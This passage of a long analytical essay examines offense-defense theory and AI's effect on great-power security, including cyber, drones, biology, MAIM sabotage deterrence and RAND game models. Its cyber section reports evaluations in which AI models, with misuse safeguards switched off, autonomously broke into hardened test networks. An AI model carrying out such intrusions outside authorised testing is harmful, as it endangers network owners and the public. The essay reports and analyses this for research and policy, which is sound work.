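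The rest of his answer concerned whether rivals can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought they could not, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles support Madariaga's view. They looked purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

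Jervis still thought states could often distinguish offense from defense well enough. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms left Japan's fleet too weak to fight far from home and the American fleet without a strong base near Japan.

The two variables produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
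|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell attack from defense | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm to attack | Rivals alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe at once |
| Rivals can tell attack from defense | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | Doubly stable: aggressors give themselves away and probably fail |

Jervis thought most of history fits the world in which defense has the advantage but looks much like attack. Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders believed attack had the advantage. Missile submarines can produce the doubly stable world, since a country has to build separate equipment to hunt its rival's submarines. Jervis treated mutual nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because each side could keep its second-strike capability at a modest cost.

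### The balance as a cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 paper *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined the balance more exactly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has forces worth $20 billion and an attacker would need $60 billion to beat them, the ratio is 3, and an attacker with $50 billion will fail. If a new weapon lowers the ratio to 2, the same attacker needs only $40 billion and can win, although neither side has changed its spending.

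The ratio, r, also determines whether rivals can be safe at the same time. If each can use all its forces for attack, a state is safe when its rival spends less than r times as much. Two states can both meet this condition only if r is above 1. When r is 0.5, a state facing $20 billion of forces needs more than $40 billion, its rival then needs more than $80 billion, and the race has no natural end.

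Safety is harder to achieve with more powers. If n powers spend equally, each is safe from all the others combined only if r is above n − 1, so with five powers r would have to be above 4. Four powers are unlikely to combine against one, but the partitions of Poland show that three can.

### Whether the theory survives its critics

Critics complained that scholars defined the offense-defense balance in different ways and could not measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that military analysts already estimate whether one force could take ground from another, and that they should assume both sides use their forces as well as possible. This approach works for a particular pair of states and a particular goal, but it is much harder to apply to a whole continent or period.

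The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. In March 1918 the German army broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles, with much the same weapons that had produced three years of deadlock. It used short bombardments and small groups of infantry who moved from cover to cover. In July 1944 a British attack near Caen with about a thousand tanks failed to break through outnumbered Germans, who had arranged their defenses in depth.

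Real armies differ greatly in skill, so assuming that both sides fight well leaves this problem unsolved. AI also complicates Biddle's distinction. Armies used to need years to acquire skill, but anyone with a copy of a trained model can use the skill it provides. A technology that spreads skill may therefore shift the balance between offense and defense even without new weapons.

Lieber, who rejected the view that belief in the advantage of attack explains Germany's decisions in 1914, tested the wider theory in *War and the Engineers* (2005). He studied railways, the new rifles and artillery of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons. He found that technology seldom favored attack or defense as clearly as the theory predicts, and that beliefs about the balance rarely explained why leaders chose war. Van Evera replies that conquest has seldom been easy in modern times, but that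 leaders who wrongly thought it was easy have helped cause many wars.

Scholars dispute even whether an advantage for attack makes war more or less likely. Fearon suggested in an unpublished 1997 paper that such an advantage makes war a bigger gamble, because either side might lose everything, so cautious leaders might avoid it. The theory predicts wars poorly. It is more useful for working out who could hurt whom, and what they would spend or lose in doing so, in a precisely described contest.

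### Why more investment can help attackers first

Definitions of the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio assume that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million offsets $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this is often wrong. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker goes around it, while a wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both it and Germany had had twice the resources.

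Their main example for computers is the zero day, a software vulnerability that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. Each side finds them at random. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 vulnerabilities, assuming both sides make the same effort. The last column also assumes, unlike their model, that a quarter of the defender's fixes never reach the computers that need them.

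| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Left for the attacker if every fix is installed | Left for the attacker if a quarter of fixes are not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 23 |
| 50 | 25 | 31 |
| 80 | 16 | 32 |
| 95 | 5 | 27 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 |

When the attacker and defender both put in little effort, they mostly find different vulnerabilities, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once each side is finding more than half of the vulnerabilities, the defender has fewer left to miss, and extra effort on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, in which the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

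They treat better AI as an increase in both sides' effort. It should help attackers up to a point and defenders after that, provided defenders find most vulnerabilities faster than programmers create new ones. If both sides use similar tools and so find the same vulnerabilities, the defender does better. But as the last column shows, discovery alone does little for the defender, because someone also has to install the fixes.

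### Cyber: a hardened network for $168

The British government's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path for models to find. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

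| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended test network for the first time. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Two models have since succeeded on a harder network, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its test networks before.

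Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test: OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Members of the public would have to get around the safeguards, but a government or company that controls its own model can turn them off, so they matter much less between AI powers.

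The absence of a security team is a more serious limitation. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing an intruder at each of 32 independent steps, the intruder would finish unnoticed only 19 percent of the time.

Tests on real software and hardware show a large but less complete advance. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite."

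The pace of improvement in AI cyber capability is easier to establish than its level. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly a sixfold increase in a year. An organization that takes a year to replace an old system will therefore face much stronger attackers by the time it finishes.

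These figures measure only attack, but the balance also depends on what the same models do for defenders. A company that could use GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards could have it attack the company's own network ten times for about $1,700, then fix the weaknesses it found. Something similar is already happening with widely used software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

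Three weeks later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Most attackers were probably getting in through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

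Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, had predicted this kind of imbalance. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an AI agent experiment on someone else's network and accept that it may break things, but a hospital cannot take that risk with its own network.

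Attackers therefore have the advantage against organizations that are slow to install fixes, of which there are many. There is still little evidence about how they fare against a well-run network with an alert security team. The NCSC's advice to get the basics right is sensible, but Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and the newer models beat it every time.

Breaking into a network is also different from conquering a country. An attacker can steal or destroy data and shut down machines, but each use of a secret vulnerability risks revealing it, and the victim can usually rebuild. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that an advantage for attack in cyberspace can support defense elsewhere. A state with strong conventional forces can use cyberattacks to weaken an invader, but a weak state that relies on cyberattacks alone has no army to exploit the confusion they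 cause.

### Drones: an old mistake to avoid

AI also helps cheap drones find targets and fly when the enemy jams their radio links. Cogan and Panda applied Glaser and Kaufmann's ideas to Taiwan in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*. They concluded that drones could help Taiwan resist a Chinese invasion by raising the invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. But the benefit depends on Taiwan buying drones cheaply, keeping factories running during a war and changing how its forces fight.

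Analysts had similar hopes after the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbors. They thought that $20,000 anti-tank missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a bad investment and restored the advantage of defense. But Jervis noted in 1978 that further study had left no firm conclusion either way.

Drones probably favor the defender for now when an attacker has to cross open ground or water, because ships and vehicles are easier to spot than small teams under cover. Large numbers of drones could change this. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defense against swarms might follow the pattern they described, in which growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and helps the defender only once there are enough defenses to cover every approach.

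### Biology: days to design, months to protect

In biology the attacker's main advantage is time. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost eleven months later, and most people in poor countries waited much longer. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

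Even 100 days is long enough for an outbreak that doubles every week to grow about 20,000-fold if nothing slows it. If masks, cleaner indoor air and fewer contacts stretch the doubling time to four weeks, it grows only about 12-fold. These measures also work before anyone has identified the disease, so they don't depend on defenders responding faster than the attacker.

AI may help vaccine designers less than one might expect, because design was already the quickest step. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took most of 2020. The same may be true of attackers, who need laboratory skill as well as knowledge. In 2025 a research group that included the nonprofit SecureBio tested models on difficult practical questions in virology. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

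Access to AI models' knowledge did not make beginners competent in virology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group finished the core series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, however. Models have also improved enormously since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about those of late 2026, though it is good evidence about the models available at the time.

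States have reasons for restraint that small groups may lack. A contagious disease is hard to aim and could spread back to the country that released it. A state also has a population and territory to protect, so its rivals can threaten retaliation if they trace an attack to it.

### When the attacker is a small group

The orders of 1648, 1815 and 1945 dealt with threats from states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a new technology let small groups cause destruction on the scale of a war. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials.

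The frequency of attacks then depends mainly on how many people have access. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using such a weapon. There would be about one attack every 10,000 years if 1,000 people had access, and about ten a year if 100 million did.

Bostrom argued that a world with a black ball would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states. This amounts to an argument for a hegemon or a world authority, and balancing among great powers does not answer it. Several powers could each police their own territory, since none would want such an attack, but everyone's safety would depend on the least careful of them. His argument depends on there being a black ball, however, and nobody knows whether there is one. A government able to watch everyone would also be a serious danger.

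AI lowers the barrier for small groups mainly because capable models become widely available. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. It has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they do keep up, governments and companies will have only a few months to repair their systems before attackers' tools can do what the leading laboratories have already shown is possible.

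Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different answer in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration," or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make defense easier, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, so that people would be safer without having to rely on a central authority. In Jervis's terms, Buterin wants to move the world toward the doubly stable case. The approach suits biology very well because protections such as office air filtration don't threaten anyone.

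Defensive acceleration works less well where defensive technology also helps someone attack, as missile defenses can. A program that finds vulnerabilities is equally useful to a network's owner and to an attacker. Defensive acceleration also needs funding, and private companies may underinvest in protection that mostly benefits other people.

Defenders can also make attacks riskier for attackers. The security researcher Richard Bejtlich pointed out in 2009 that a defender needs to notice only one of an intruder's traces, so the intruder has to hide them all. This reverses the common saying that attackers have to be lucky only once, while defenders must be lucky always. Cryptographers have a related idea, the "covert adversary," who cheats only when the risk of getting caught is low enough.

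Better attribution, meaning the ability to identify who carried out an attack, could make attackers less likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the campaign. The attacker succeeds before exposure about one time in three. If investigators raise the chance of exposure to 9 percent per attempt, this falls to about one in ten. AI can make each attempt nearly free, but these odds stay the same unless it also changes the chance of success or exposure per attempt.

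Identifying attackers deters them only if they care about being exposed and the victim can punish them. States and criminals who want to enjoy their profits usually care, but a group that expects to die in its attack does not. Identification may also become harder if many attackers use the same hacking frameworks and open models, because the tools will be weaker evidence of who used them.

Some critics go further and argue that the whole approach would fail with superintelligence. Defensive technology and attribution both depend on the victim surviving the first attack and being able to respond. A superintelligence might invent a weapon that leaves nobody able to respond, or build up its forces somewhere its rivals cannot watch. This possibility is hard to rule out, but its probability is also hard to estimate, and it depends on one side getting far ahead of the others.

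### Why AI may have no single balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, since each one belongs to a particular goal, form of conflict and pair of opponents. The evidence on AI supports them, because Jervis's two variables give different answers in different contests:

| Contest in late 2026 | Who seems to have the advantage | Can rivals tell attack from defense? |
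|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a poorly maintained network | Attacker | No, the same model can do both |
| Breaking into a hardened network with an alert security team | Unclear | No |
| Crossing defended ground or water under drone attack | Probably the defender | Partly, from range and numbers |
| Causing an epidemic | Attacker, until countermeasures arrive | Yes for filters and masks, no for laboratories |

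Nuclear weapons add another contest, in which the defender's safety depends on its second-strike capability.

An average across these contests would be misleading, because the attacker chooses where to strike, and a country that is strong in three of them may still be in trouble because of the fourth. But a country that loses badly in one can respond in another. The United States, for example, could answer a ruinous cyberattack with sanctions or missiles. Whether an advantage for cyber attackers threatens a major power's survival therefore depends on what they can reach through the network. Stealing a company's files would leave the country's armed forces intact, but disabling its nuclear command systems might not.

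## 2014 to 2025: from a single AI winner to deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether superintelligence would leave the world with one dominant power or several. He called a world with a single top decision-maker a singleton, and a world of competing powers multipolar. A singleton could form if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to dominate all rivals.

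Bostrom thought that whether a single project would win depended mostly on how fast AI improved. If one project is six months ahead of another and AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom thought AI might speed up its own development so much that the leader went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days. No other project would then have time to catch up, which is why many readers of his book expected a single winner.

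Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives several reasons to doubt that an AI lead would let one country dominate the others. China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, it could probably steal American models, and countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. An article in Lawfare adds that new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them. But a lead might last even without military conquest. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AI lead that becomes lasting and reinforces itself.

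Nobody knows who is right, but a government may act on the fear of a single winner long before anyone finds out.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on that fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual name for nuclear deterrence between the superpowers.

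They argue that a state watching a rival build superintelligence is in danger whatever happens. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Because of the commitment problem, a promise of restraint would reassure nobody. The state will therefore sabotage the project while it still can. A rival that expects this will hold back or negotiate.

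Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. Spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. Sabotage them covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. Attack them openly with cyberweapons.
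4. Destroy data centers with missiles, drones or other physical attacks.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with less severe actions gives the rival a chance to stop. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and to accept checks such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that it looks like a bid for dominance. Leaving data centers exposed would keep the threat of sabotage credible, roughly as leaving cities undefended under the ABM Treaty kept the threat of nuclear retaliation credible.

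That exposure conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favors MAIM has a reason not to give laboratories the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and interfere. Weaker security would also make dangerous AI easier to steal.

### No clear line to cross

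In nuclear deterrence, everyone knows that a nuclear attack will bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equally clear trigger. A country could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, much as Hitler gradually overturned the European settlement in the 1930s.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, argues that a line around AI research is especially hard to draw because a model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably get better at AI research too. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

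Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a workable red line. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

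Vague threats best deter acts that few governments have much reason to commit, such as shutting down the American power grid in peacetime. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies plan to automate their own research. Each step toward that may be profitable, and a threat that leaves unclear which step would trigger it gives companies little reason to skip any particular one, even if rivals can observe what they are doing.

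### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The threat of retaliation may deter a country from attacking a rival's data centers. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They expect governments to accept harsher measures as they grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that the saboteur can stay anonymous, since sabotage ruins a project whether or not anyone knows who did it. A state could hide its role in corrupting a training run, but not in a missile strike.

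Their use of the American nuclear threat also creates a problem for their argument. If the threat deters cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it probably protects American data centers from some of the cyberattacks that MAIM requires.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI program, which is about all it would lose if it defied the threat and was sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and having its project wrecked leaves it 10 worse off than stopping voluntarily. If rivals have a chance q of wrecking the project, racing is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, while stopping is worth 0. The state will race unless q is above about 91 percent. If rivals have only an even chance of success, they must raise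 the loss from 10 to more than 100 to deter the state, and they can hardly do that by threatening data centers alone.

MIRI makes the same point in terms of deterrence theory. Sabotage is a form of denial, and if it cannot guarantee that the project fails, the deterring state has to add punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and that sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods would push it toward safer ones. This is a reasonable argument for using sabotage to slow a rival, but it implies that the threat may not stop the race.

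### How much time sabotage would buy

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI expects smaller attacks to cause only delays, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

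Hendrycks and Khoja address the number of targets only by saying that AI projects are now easy to sabotage. Data centers are huge, expensive and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Data centers have since proved vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, disrupting banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to hit far more than three sites in the United States or China.

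Destroying a country's computers delays it only briefly if it keeps installing new ones. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is on course to have 300 in a year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the planned deliveries still arrive. After a year the country has 210 units, and it reaches 300 about three months late. Cutting off its supply of chips would delay it far longer. But most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so attacking the factories there would hurt many countries and could start a war over the island.

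### Deterrence turned upside down

Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. A state close to superintelligence might soon be able to block any attack, so its rivals would have to act early, on uncertain evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

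Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They think the danger comes from the AI race itself. They argue that without cooperation, rational governments will escalate anyway, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreed escalation ladder would at least make the confrontation more orderly.

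They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. German leaders in 1914 did not need a doctrine of sabotage to worry about how strong Russia would be by 1917. But a doctrine also leads to preparations, and a rival that finds hidden malware in its data centers has to guess whether it is a warning or the start of an attack. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

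Mazarr's comparison needs qualifying, because wrecking a rival's data centers would leave its nuclear forces intact, and the rival would not have to launch its missiles quickly or lose them. In Schelling's terms, the gain from surprise could be large in the AI race and still small in a nuclear war. Because those forces would survive, MAIM is less dangerous than a counterforce attack, but the victim could also retaliate with its full nuclear arsenal.

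More AI powers would make mistakes more likely. If each of four rivals had a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly deciding that a project had crossed the line, and they judged independently, the chance of at least one unjustified attack would be about 19 percent a year.

Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to invest in resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends much the same. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

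### What the RAND games add

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest version, each country chooses once. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both held back. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the American payoff first:

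| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

MAIM works as deterrence if the threat of sabotage restrains both sides and neither has to carry it out. In the equilibrium of Root's game, however, both sides carry it out and end up worse off, which is close to what happened in the war games that MIRI describes.

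Repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible, because each side can later punish the other for cheating. With the payoffs above, and each year counting 90 percent as much as the year before, lasting restraint is worth 30 to each country. A country that cheats once and then faces sabotage forever gets only 14. Root nevertheless concludes that repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the competition worse.

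Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other usually have a reason to show restraint, but that reason could disappear if the contest might end suddenly. If there is a 50 percent chance each year that a breakthrough will end the game, future rewards and punishments count for much less. Lasting restraint is then worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so each country cheats. AI rivals may be less sure than the Cold War superpowers were that they will face each other again the following year.

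Root's last model adds dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse of AI and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These dangers could make cooperation possible, at least on stopping the spread of dangerous systems.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, which shows why shared danger matters so much. The model leaves out sabotage. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but makes the resulting AI riskier.

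In an example with invented numbers, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A country that accelerates alone wins 90 percent of the time. If the winner accelerated, the added danger reduces what both countries get.

| What happens | A country's payoff if the danger costs 3 | A country's payoff if the danger costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
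| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 0.1 | −5.3 |
| Both accelerate | 3 | −3 |

When the danger does 3 points of harm, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both get 3 when they could have had 6. When it does 9, a country prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though countries may still race.

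*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real race is a "trust dilemma" of this second kind. It contends that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it also makes the race extremely dangerous, because the race risks war and loss of control. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

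The answer depends heavily on how dangerous advanced AI is, which none of these models can establish. What governments believe about the danger also matters. Two governments that put the danger at 3 will race even if it is 9, so shared evidence about the risks might do more to restrain governments than threats of sabotage.

### Order, blueprint or preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the way states will behave by default and as an arrangement worth strengthening. Delaney put numbers on the prediction, treating the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

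- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will work as described. The same probabilities imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgments, but if they are roughly right, a dangerous confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as success.

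There is little evidence that MAIM already exists as an order. MIRI asked in 2025 why states had not yet gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Mazarr later saw no sign that American or Chinese leaders expected a sudden, decisive defeat. Data centers are vulnerable, and governments may one day have a strong motive to attack them, but a security order also requires some shared understanding of what is forbidden.

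States could perhaps build such an order around earlier and more visible limits. MIRI suggests restricting the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Covert sabotage might then help enforce an agreement that both sides could check. This would be closer to the arms control of 1972, but with a harsher penalty for cheating, than to the unilateral threats that MAIM begins with.

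However, if a government ordered physical strikes on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers because the rival would soon be too strong to resist, it would be starting a preventive war for the reason Fearon described, even if it hoped to keep the war small. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will keep the peace for some years, until states can replace it with a form of deterrence that they can verify.

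## 2025 and 2026: whether second strike survives AI, and whether AI has its own

A government that lost its data centers to a rival's sabotage could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless the rival's AI had also found a way to neutralize them. If it had, the rival could threaten anyone without fear of a reply, and might become a hegemon. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take away a country's second-strike capability:

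- Find and destroy all its weapons at once, including submarines at sea and missiles on trucks.
- Disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate.
- Build missile defenses that can stop whatever it fires back.

### Why Fearon and Geist expect deterrence to survive

James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why a state might fear such a rival, expects all of these to fail against a country that looks after its forces. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he complains that nobody can discuss policy sensibly if writers may credit AI with any power that physics allows, so he asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

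One difficulty is that an attacker would need to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. The attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps that must all succeed. If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the whole attack works about 90 percent of the time, but if each works 99.9 percent of the time, that falls to about 37 percent. Without realistic tests, an attacker could hardly tell how reliable each step was, and an AI would have no data for checking its estimate.

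Randomness also limits what an AI can predict. If a general chooses a route of attack by flipping a coin in private, an AI cannot know the route before the order goes out. Missiles that change course at random in flight pose a similar problem for defenses.

Fearon also draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist examines sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one picture. He argues that the calculations needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, and that a defender can make them harder by adding decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes his related claim that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" because it makes deception more effective. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones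 could imitate missile submarines and that AI could splice fake images into a satellite feed.

The argument about computing is weaker than it sounds. Even if no computer can solve a problem in every case, one might still solve the attacker's particular case, or come close enough. The argument about deception is stronger, since a few convincing decoys could spoil an attack that had to be nearly perfect.

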